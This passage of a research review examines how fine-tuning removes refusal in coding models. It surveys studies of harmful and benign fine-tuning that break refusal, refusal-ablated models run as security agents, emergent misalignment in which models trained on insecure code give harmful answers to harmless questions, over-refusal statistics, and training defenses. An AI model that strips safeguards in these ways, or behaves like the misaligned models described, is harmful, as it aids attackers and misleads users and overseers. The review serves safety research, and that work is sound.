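Results from coding tasks fit less well. Hahm and colleagues made their fine-tuned Llama agent begin every reply with "I can't". Refusals rose from 0% to 100% on harmful web tasks, but only from 2.6% to 11.1% on harmful coding tasks, where the attack success rate was still 48.1%. The phrase also disrupted the agent's work on harmless coding tasks, where success fell from 84.3% to 46.8%.

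Tian and colleagues observed something similar without forcing the opening of the response. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on one of the code-related harmful datasets and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 100 of these, the model's initial probability of refusing was above 0.6. Yet 83 of the 110 responses began with a refusal and then gave harmful content. This happened even for 22 of the 32 requests with an initial refusal probability above 0.9. Checking for refusal phrases would have marked all 83 responses as safe.

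Training on the general harmful dataset seems to have damaged the same model differently. The average probability of a refusal opening fell from 0.86 to 0.05. The two measurements used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that harmful training can either remove the opening or leave it in place and break what follows. The shallow account explains the first kind of damage well but not the second, since even untuned base models usually stayed safe after an apology. Tian and colleagues therefore propose a defense that trains the whole refusal as well as its start.

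### Why later tokens might learn less

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, try to explain why safety tuning would be shallow in the first place. They argue that it starts to change the whole reply but doesn't finish the job, because later tokens give a weaker training signal. They measure the signal from the token yₜ at position t by the size of its gradient, which tells training how to change the weights θ:

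G(t) = ‖∇θ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)‖

An early token influences everything that follows, so the weights that affect it also receive corrections from many later tokens. The last tokens contribute only to their own predictions. As a result, the argument goes, the later part of a reply keeps more of the base model's behavior.

To find those habits, the researchers look for "base-favored" tokens, which the base model considers more likely than the chat model does:

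Bₜ = {v : P_base(v) > P_chat(v)}

There were about 45 such tokens at early positions in harmful contexts, compared with 30 in harmless ones. At later positions the counts were 35 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

The counts are weak evidence of incomplete learning. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a chat model can't raise the probability of some tokens without lowering that of others. Suppose the base model starts a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "I" 40% of the time, and safety tuning changes these to 10% and 90%. "Sure" then counts as base-favored because the tuning worked. The counts were also highest at the start of the reply, where learning should be most complete. The base model was Llama 3.1 while the chat model was Llama 3, so some of the differences may not come from safety tuning.

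An experiment that changed the model's output is more convincing. Before choosing each token, the software lowered the scores of base-favored tokens:

new score = chat score − α × (base score − chat score)

The number α controls the strength of the correction. With the correction, attack success in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2% on harmful requests where the reply had already started to comply, while most scores on general tests changed by only a point or two. The base model's remaining preferences therefore seem to help harmful replies continue, but the experiment doesn't show that weak gradients are why they remain.

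If later tokens are undertrained, more training on them should make refusal last longer. Bach and colleagues trained four chat models this way and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses 12.3% of the time, compared with 25.3% without the extra training. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 4.4% compared with 21.4%, and for the two Qwen models it was roughly halved. This supports the prediction, but the models still lost some refusal, so undertrained later tokens can't be the whole explanation.

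The examples used in safety tuning might explain shallowness just as well. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't normally write answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once is almost never penalized for what it would have written if it hadn't refused. On this view, training has little effect on later tokens because it hardly ever covers them.

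*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence that the choice of training matters. It compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and the effect continued well into the reply. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO. Both models generated one token at a time, so generating text this way doesn't make shallow safety tuning unavoidable.

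If safety tuning barely affects later tokens, code completion is close to a worst case, because a model completing a half-written malicious file starts in the middle of harmful text. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

The evidence mostly suggests that models can still recognize harmful requests after further training weakens refusal. Tian and colleagues tested this in three of their models by training simple classifiers to separate harmful from benign requests using only the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

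After harmful fine-tuning, the models' late layers still contained the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC that stayed above 0.97. But the same models answered almost all of HarmBench's cybersecurity requests, with attack success rates of 97% to 98%.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm also persist far into a reply and become clearer as a harmful reply goes on. These signs appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and were much weaker in the reply's ordinary tokens. An infilling prompt contains no such markers, so a code model may not show the same signs while filling a gap.

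Guo and colleagues describe the problem as one of routing. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to represent harmful content, and safety tuning connects that representation to refusal. Benign fine-tuning then disrupts the connection and leaves the representation mostly intact. They measure the result with a margin at each layer ℓ:

m(ℓ) = (highest score of a refusal token) − (highest score of a compliance token)

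The refusal and compliance scores at layer ℓ come from passing that layer's activation straight to the model's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. A positive margin means the refusal score is higher than the compliance score. In a safety-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin became positive near the output. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive.

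Copying the safety-tuned model's last-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original margin. But that activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it is nearly the same as copying the answer. It is more informative that copying activations from earlier layers had less effect. The fine-tuned model's later layers must have been pushing the reply back towards compliance, which fits the routing account.

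Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. After benign fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz. They think this is why refusal breaks so easily. But the increase could partly result from the breakage, because their measure uses gradients of the refusal's probability, and these tend to be large when a model gives the correct text a low probability.

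If the routing account is right, refusal should be easy to recover, and it was. A few safety examples restored it. Starting each reply with a fixed apology partly restored it without retraining, cutting the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% on one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% on another. Guo and colleagues argue that the models' knowledge about safety must have survived, because an apology adds none. But in the 2024 tests, an apology had nearly the same effect on base models that had never had safety tuning. The recovery shows that a model can continue a refusal that has already been started, which it could probably do before safety tuning.

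Some researchers attribute the damage to refusal to gradient conflict, in which certain benign examples push the weights in a direction that undoes safety tuning. If so, leaving out those examples should protect the model. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select examples with as little conflict as possible, but attack success still reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Conflict seems to make the damage worse in most cases, but isn't necessary for it.

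Alssum and colleagues instead treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They found that methods designed to prevent forgetting also helped preserve safety. Forgetting should usually get worse with more training, and with LoRA the damage did grow with the amount of data. But when all of Llama's weights were trained, attack success was slightly higher after the small dataset (75.4%) than after the large one (71.2%). Forgetting may therefore contribute more to the damage from long training than to the sudden early loss.

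These accounts overlap. Shallow safety tuning could work by creating a connection between recognizing harm and starting a refusal, and incomplete learning would explain why little else backs it up. The routing account has the best evidence for benign fine-tuning, but Guo and colleagues tested only two general-purpose chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their margin covers only the first token, so it can't explain the Qwen2.5-Coder responses that began with a refusal and then complied.

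The classifiers don't prove that the original safety mechanism survived either, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. They trained a new classifier for each version of each model, and a new classifier can find the information even if it has moved somewhere the rest of the model no longer uses. It might also pick up differences in wording between harmful and benign requests that have little to do with refusal.

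The paper's own measurements suggest that the information did move. The direction separating harmful from benign requests turned by an average of 54.4 degrees during harmful fine-tuning (a cosine similarity of about 0.58), and by 72 degrees in Llama 3.2 3B. The paper also reports that 43.7% to 55.2% of the neurons it associated with safety became less active, but about half would do so if the changes were random, so this is little evidence of whether training suppressed them.

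A better test would be to apply the original model's classifier, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. If the classifier still worked, fine-tuning would at least have left the signal in the same form. Researchers would then need to strengthen that signal in the fine-tuned model and see whether the model again refused to write malicious code.

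## How does a coding model behave once refusal is gone?

A chat model that has lost its refusals still follows instructions and answers in the style it learned, but it also complies with harmful requests. It doesn't necessarily get better at harmful tasks, and it usually doesn't start causing harm unprompted.

A simple calculation shows what to expect if refusal is the only thing that changes. Suppose a model refuses a share r of tasks and succeeds at a share q of those it attempts. If the refused tasks are no harder than the others, then

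success rate = (1 − r) × q

and removing refusal raises the success rate by r × q. A model that refuses 80% of tasks and succeeds at 30% of the rest would go from 6% to 30%. A model that never refused would gain nothing, so any change in its results must have another cause.

### Security agents with and without refusal

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four chat models with modified versions, published by others, in which refusal was weakened or removed. The models worked as agents on 30 small security tasks in local code with deliberate flaws. They had to find a flaw, check whether an attacker could reach it, show that it could be triggered, verify a patch or write a report. Each version attempted every task five times. As a control, the models did 20 ordinary coding tasks in two sets. The table shows success rates for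 the original and modified versions.

| Model | Security tasks | Ordinary coding, first set | Ordinary coding, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 0.0% → 40.0% | 0.0% → 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% → 10.7% | 0.0% → 51.7% | 0.0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% → 0.0% | 1.7% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The modified Gemma models did much better on security tasks, but refusal can't explain the difference because the original models never refused. The modified models also gained more on ordinary coding than on security work.

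The original Gemma models failed all 200 of their ordinary coding runs. Models of this size should manage some small bug fixes, so the Gemma models were probably a poor match for the test software. In an early test on ten security tasks, incorrect tool use caused all 50 of the original 31B model's runs to fail, compared with 1 of 50 for the modified version. David and Gervais then made the software more tolerant, which removed those failures, but the original model still solved none of the ten tasks. In one run, it read the right file and then named the wrong function.

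The Qwen difference, eight successes to three, could easily be chance. The modified Llama model was clearly worse at using tools, with tool failures in 124 of 150 security runs compared with 35 for the original. Removing its refusals may have damaged other abilities too.

The modified models didn't consistently take more unsafe actions, such as trying to leave the isolated test system. The modified 26B Gemma model took unsafe actions in 5.3% of runs and the modified Llama model in 3.3%, while the modified Qwen and 31B Gemma models never did. None of the models solved the hardest tasks, which required working proof that a flaw could be triggered or that a patch had fixed it.

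David and Gervais warn that these pairs are "not clean causal counterfactuals" for safety tuning. Someone who modifies a model may also change its chat template, store its weights at a different precision or train it on new data. They decided to attribute a gap to safety tuning only if it met four conditions, one of which was that ordinary coding showed no similar gap. The Gemma results did not meet that condition. The study is therefore good evidence about the particular model versions tested, but it only weakly supports conclusions about how refusal affects a security agent.

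### Why it isn't a base model again

Refusing is only one of the responses a model learns in chat training, and losing it leaves most of the others in place.

If a user asked for a password stealer, a chat model without refusal would write the program, and might well explain how to run it and offer to add features. A base model might not treat the prompt as a request. The chat model would still expect prompts in its chat template and write in the tone it learned from its developer's examples.

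The modified Qwen model fits this description. Its reports cited the right files and evidence about as well as the original model's, scoring 3.21 out of 5 compared with 3.17. To produce them, it had to follow instructions and call tools in a fixed format over several rounds, which would probably be difficult for a base model.

A chat model without refusal can therefore be more useful to an attacker than the base model it came from. The MalwareBench results for CodeGen and the chat models are consistent with this. The gap in usefulness should be narrower in autocomplete, where the attacker supplies most of the program. Losing refusal should also change less there, since chat models seldom refuse completions.

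### Helpful-only models

Developers make their own "helpful-only" models for testing, which have had chat training but are meant to answer every request, harmful or not. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a helpful-only GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse. The study also used a helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, which still refused in some areas although its training had included no safety data. It may have learned those refusals from other text, as some base models seem to do.

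A helpful-only model lets a developer estimate what a model could do for someone who had removed its refusals. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made such an estimate for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They trained the model further until it refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts, while preserving its general abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

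The effect of removing refusal depended on how often the original model had refused. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original scored about 0% because it always refused, while the version trained for biology beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The original never refused on the hacking tests, so refusals had not lowered its scores there. Training on hacking challenges raised the score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. No version beat OpenAI's o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

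OpenAI concluded in the model card that gpt-oss-120b did not reach its "High" risk threshold in either field, even after this training. METR (2025), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that better tools might have revealed greater capabilities. Their hacking tests used competition puzzles and simulations. A model that never refuses a puzzle might still refuse a plain request for ransomware, so these tests probably understate how much harmful help the original model's refusals prevented.

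In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer requests from approved security professionals. The model completed 95.0% of requests for advanced work such as building chains of exploits, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Turning off the filters around Sol raised its rate only to 2.0%, so nearly all of Sol's refusals must have come from the model itself.

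The more compliant model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, wasn't better at everything. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, it did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed answers. Sol without its filters also did best in the standard setting of ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, so it could do advanced offensive work that it would usually have declined if asked directly. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber also had specialist training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of greater compliance.

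### Harm that nobody asked for

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in Nature, Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to harmless requests. This is a different problem from complying with harmful requests.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with vulnerable code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

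The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected for showing interesting behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how the model behaved in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model.

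Betley and colleagues also trained models on three comparison datasets. Secure code didn't cause broad misalignment, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The researchers suggested that the model was learning from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself. Models trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently from those trained on insecure code.

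Later experiments support this last distinction. Wang and colleagues asked the helpful-only GPT-4o 44 mostly harmless questions, and it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code made it broadly misaligned. The safety-tuned GPT-4o became about as misaligned after the same training, so safety tuning had given it no real protection.

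Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found the opposite combination. They trained a Qwen2.5 chat model on risky financial advice. It began to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but its behavior on a benchmark of harmful requests changed little. The two problems can therefore occur separately:

| Model | Response to a harmful request | Response to a harmless question |
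|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned chat model | Usually refuses | Ordinary answer |
| Helpful-only model | Usually complies | Ordinary answer in most areas |
| Emergently misaligned model | Often still refuses | Sometimes harmful |

A refusal benchmark could miss the model in the last row. That model might be the more dangerous one for an honest user of a coding tool, who would have no reason to expect harm.

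### When the question looks like code

The teaching experiment has held up less well. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. In GPT-4o, the rate with this note was only 0.3%.

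In another replication, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 7.3% of the time even without such a cue, compared with 1.8% to 5.3% for models trained on the plain insecure code. This suggests that stating a good purpose doesn't reliably prevent the problem. It doesn't show that the teaching data is worse, because the error ranges are wide and overlap.

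Answer format can matter even more. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On normal questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. Telling the models to write each answer as a Python string raised the rates to 25.0% and 43.3%. Mixtures with only 20% insecure code gave rates of 22.3% and 31.2% in this format.

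Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations largely fixed GPT-4o's misalignment. Its misalignment rate in the Python format fell to 0.41%, still higher than on normal questions. Because people normally use coding models to work with code, a developer who tests one only with chat questions could conclude that it is safe and release a model that misbehaves inside source files.

### Which models does this affect?

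Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted it as affected only if the insecure version was significantly less aligned than the secure version. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were affected in both training runs. Three others were affected in one of two runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, which are also very large or commercial.

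Two of the three partly affected models were base models. Schreiber and Goldstein could test them because their prompts were unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", instead of questions. On a 10-point scale, training on insecure code lowered the alignment of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base by 2.29 points more than training on secure code did in one run, and by a statistically insignificant 1.34 points more in the other. Base models have little or no safety tuning to lose, so if the effect is real, it can't just be the loss of refusal.

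One paper describes emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. In the affected models, an average of 93% of the learning on the coding task took place before misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have avoided most of the harm. This is useful advice, but the evidence is a bit weaker than it looks, because a model counted as still safe if its drop in alignment wasn't statistically significant, and a small drop could easily go undetected. Stopping early also requires the developer to notice the problem, and a test with ordinary questions may not reveal it.

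### Persona or nearby data?

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a "toxic persona". They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad data. One feature, linked to morally dubious characters in the model's training text, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model learns to predict what the sort of character who writes bad code would say, so it gives bad answers on other topics too.

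Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that a model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each test prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A correlation of −1 would mean that a more distant prompt always drew a less harmful answer.

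The relationship is probably weaker than that for any single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that gave the best result for each model. However, the pattern appeared across many layers, and an experiment supports their account. When they converted training data between advice and code formats without changing its content, the code version produced about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions.

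This fits the results with Python strings. Training has more effect on answers that resemble the training data, whether code or advice. That pattern is also hard to explain with a single persona that takes over the whole model, though the distance measurements don't rule out a persona that appears only in certain contexts. Li and colleagues also found that the directions associated with misalignment in models trained on medical advice were similar to those in models trained on financial advice, but almost unrelated to those in models trained on insecure code. A monitor built to detect emergent misalignment from advice might therefore miss the kind that comes from code.

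In both accounts, the model acquires emergent misalignment from particular data. When a model loses refusal, it simply stops declining requests it could already have fulfilled. The same training data can cause both changes, especially if it contains harmful answers, so researchers need to test for each separately.

### How much does the loss matter in practice?

Some of the specialists who red-teamed Code Llama for Meta in 2023 said that writing the code wasn't the main barrier for attackers. If they were right, a coding model without refusals would add little to what attackers could already do.

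OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss supported this view, since even a version trained for hacking couldn't carry out a network attack on its own. Models without refusal also couldn't do the hardest tasks in the study of security agents.

Public agencies have since tested much more capable open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models in mid-2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI also says that the models' safeguards barely affected its tests and that people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse refusal training.

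In July 2026, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, though the simulation had no active defenders.

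These findings weaken the 2023 argument, which was about writing malicious code. An agent that explores a network, chooses targets and fixes its own mistakes can do much of the work that used to require a skilled attacker. According to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance has also warned that AI is lowering barriers for malicious actors and shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its use in attacks.

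But removing refusal adds little danger if a model rarely refuses anyway. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. In the formula above, r is close to zero for GLM-5.2, and most of the added risk comes from a higher q. Removing refusal would matter far more in a model like Claude Opus 4.7, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release.

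Refusals also hinder defenders. OpenAI says it made GPT-5.6-Cyber more compliant partly because security researchers had complained about persistent refusals from the previous version. It limits access to approved users and monitors them, and The Next Web quotes the company's warning that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment".

The red teamers' point therefore still seems mostly right for autocomplete, but a capable agent that no longer refuses could give an unskilled attacker most of the skills they lack.

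## Can refusal be preserved, restored or moved to another model?

Refusal can survive even deliberately harmful fine-tuning if whoever runs the training protects it. Developers can also add refusal to a coding model and partly restore it after damage. But almost all the evidence comes from chat requests, and nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on infilling.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

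Harmful fine-tuning can stop a model from starting a refusal, or leave the refusal's opening intact but break what follows. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian and colleagues propose SafeHold, a defense that addresses both problems. They designed it for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data.

Before training, the company chooses eight harmful requests and writes one refusal to use for all of them. It also records the probabilities that the original model gives to the first token of its reply to each request. Every training step then minimizes a loss with three parts:

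L = L_customer + 0.6 L_first + L_refusal

The first part is the usual loss on the customer's data. The second, L_first, uses the KL divergence introduced earlier to measure how far the first-token probabilities have moved from their original values, averaged over the eight requests.

Suppose the original model starts its reply with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If fine-tuning changes these to 30% and 70%, the penalty for that request is about 1.03. If it changes them only to 85% and 15%, the penalty is about 0.01.

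L_refusal is the average negative log probability of the tokens in the written refusal, each given the request and the refusal so far. It penalizes a model that would start with "I'm sorry" and then answer the request.

Tian and colleagues tested SafeHold on the five chat models from their harmful fine-tuning experiment and compared it with other defenses. LiSA alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data. Buffer-and-Reinforce adds a separately trained safety module after fine-tuning. The method from *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges some layers of the fine-tuned model with those of a safety-tuned one. The table shows averages over the five models. Attack success covers three sets of malicious-code and cybersecurity requests, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models fully refused.

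| Version | Attack success | Over-refusal | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat models | 52.03% | 4.34% | 41.95% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defense | 95.08% | 58.95% | 38.17% |
| SafeMERGE | 82.75% | 16.62% | 34.51% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 49.82% | 5.46% | 33.42% |
| LiSA | 47.37% | 10.76% | 34.76% |
| SafeHold | 23.05% | 2.73% | 48.41% |

Compared with undefended fine-tuning, SafeHold cut attack success by 72.03 percentage points and raised HumanEval scores by 10.24 points. The defended models also complied with far fewer harmful requests than the original models did, which accounts for about 29 of the 72 points. After defended training, compliance with RMCBench requests varied by model, at 9.55% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 25.28% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

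Training on the whole refusal mattered more than the first-token penalty. With only the penalty, attack success averaged 71.91%. Adding the first token of the written refusal lowered it to 61.68%. Training on the whole refusal without the penalty gave 43.34%, and the full method gave 23.05%. This supports the idea that a model can learn to start a refusal without learning to finish it.

The result depends heavily on the weight on L_refusal. In the published results, halving this weight raises average attack success to about 48.5%, slightly worse than LiSA, and over-refusal to about 13%. Doubling it raises average attack success to about 37.6% and over-refusal to about 16%. The researchers used the same benchmarks to justify their choice of weight, so SafeHold's lead over the other methods is probably smaller than it looks. They also used only one random seed in these comparisons, so some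 of the differences may be due to chance.

The HumanEval improvement is also hard to interpret. Training on harmful examples shouldn't make a model better at programming than it was originally. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B started at 67.68%, whereas Ren and colleagues measured 88.4% for the same model in their infilling work. Tian and colleagues stored the models at reduced precision and may have prompted them differently, so some of the gain could come from better-formatted answers. We can conclude that SafeHold didn't damage coding ability in this test, but not that it improves it.

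The main results all come from training on entirely harmful data, so they don't show how well an honest customer's model would learn its task under the same penalties. SafeHold also requires the company to control the training, because someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it privately can leave out the extra losses.

### Adding refusal to coding models

Some coding models refuse too rarely for their existing refusal behavior to be worth preserving. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) trained nine chat models to refuse malicious coding requests, using a mix of about 10,000 safety examples and 10,000 ordinary coding tasks. The safety examples included requests split into parts, like those in the MOCHA benchmark. The ordinary tasks were meant to keep the models from losing their programming ability.

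The researchers kept logic bombs, programs that do damage when a certain event occurs, out of the training data. The average refusal rate rose from 27.5% to 55.2% on new requests from the categories in the training data, and from 17.1% to 40.0% on logic bombs. The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of malware types, although the same process generated the training and test prompts.

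RMCBench is a stronger test because another group wrote it. The average refusal rate on it rose from 29.8% to 51.6%, but gains varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B rose from 66.4% to 90.2%, while the 0.5-billion-parameter version rose only from 16.0% to 20.3%. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 28.1 points on RMCBench, but the nine results in their table average 21.8. They seem to have divided the total by seven instead of nine. The same error would explain the 32.4-point gain they report on another benchmark, where the correct average is 25.2.

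The average score on two programming benchmarks fell by only about 0.9 points, and the largest drop was 3.9 points, in the smallest Qwen model. This is good evidence that developers can add refusal to a coding model with little loss of ordinary programming ability.

Zhou and colleagues give no over-refusal results, so it is unclear whether the models also began to refuse legitimate security work. Programming benchmarks are a poor substitute because exercises such as sorting lists don't look like malware. In a published example, a trained model helped with the early, harmless steps of a conversation and refused only once the purpose became clear. That is the right behavior, but a few examples can't show how often a model would refuse someone testing their own network.

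### Refusing partway through a reply

A code-completion model is often given harmful text that is already partly written. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse in this situation. They had found that Llama 3 8B Instruct almost never refused once it had started to answer. In 800 tests, it refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice.

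Each training example has a harmful request q, a refusal r and a harmful answer h. The loss is

L = −log P(r | q, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The first term gives the model the first k tokens of the harmful answer and teaches it to continue with the refusal. k is random, so the switch to refusal can come anywhere. The second term teaches the model to predict "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. A 200-token answer therefore gives the model 200 chances to learn to stop, compared with one from the first term. Neither term trains the model to write the harmful text.

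Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful ones, then tested the resulting models under six kinds of attack. Two of the attacks resemble completion. One presents the request as text to continue, without chat markers, and the other asks the model to complete a piece of code in which the harmful request only gradually appears. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 70B.

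| Training | Text completion | Code completion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| With partial harmful answers | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| Both | 4.0% | 21.5% |

This defense has the best evidence for completion of those discussed here. It also worked on Meta's finished Llama 3 70B Instruct, where it cut attack success from 90.0% to 5.5% on text completion and from 80.5% to 5.5% on code completion. Training the model to refuse after a harmful beginning stopped most text attacks, but it didn't reduce code attacks until the model also learned to stop at every position.

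The code test still differs from programming in an editor. Its code mostly disguises a general harmful request, and the model doesn't have to recognize ransomware from a half-written program or fit its output to the code after the cursor. The paper gives no scores for programming ability. On tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, the 70-billion-parameter model's average fell only slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4.

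The cost was over-refusal, which rose from 18.8% to 64.0% on XSTest. This isn't surprising, because a model that can refuse at any point has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly refused 0.1% of the time at each token, independently, the chance of at least one mistake in a 200-token reply would be

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Adding 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones lowered over-refusal to 18.0%, while average attack success rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%. Those prompts came from XSTest, though the researchers tested on the remaining XSTest prompts. A coding version would need its own borderline examples, such as requests for penetration-testing tools or backup software that encrypts files.

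### Teaching reasons instead of stock phrases

The wording of the refusals in the training data also affects over-refusal. The 2026 study *Refuse without Refusal* tested this by safety-tuning four base models, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. Only the safety responses varied. Some gave a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", some only explained why the request was harmful, and some did both.

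The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Safety responses used in training | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

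Dropping the stock phrase made the model much more helpful and only slightly less safe. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Dropping the phrase barely changed either model's average score on tests designed to get past refusals.

Repeated wording, rather than the refusal itself, may be part of the problem. Llama complied with 44% of one set of harmless requests when every safety explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", compared with 71% when there was no fixed opening. A model can apparently learn to link alarming words with a familiar opening and give less weight to the rest of the request.

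Another experiment tested this by adding the stock refusal only to examples containing one chosen word, such as "shoot". Compliance with harmless questions about shooting then fell from 88% to 72%. The researchers conclude that the effect was limited to the chosen word. Most of their results support this, but compliance with questions about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the chosen word was a different one.

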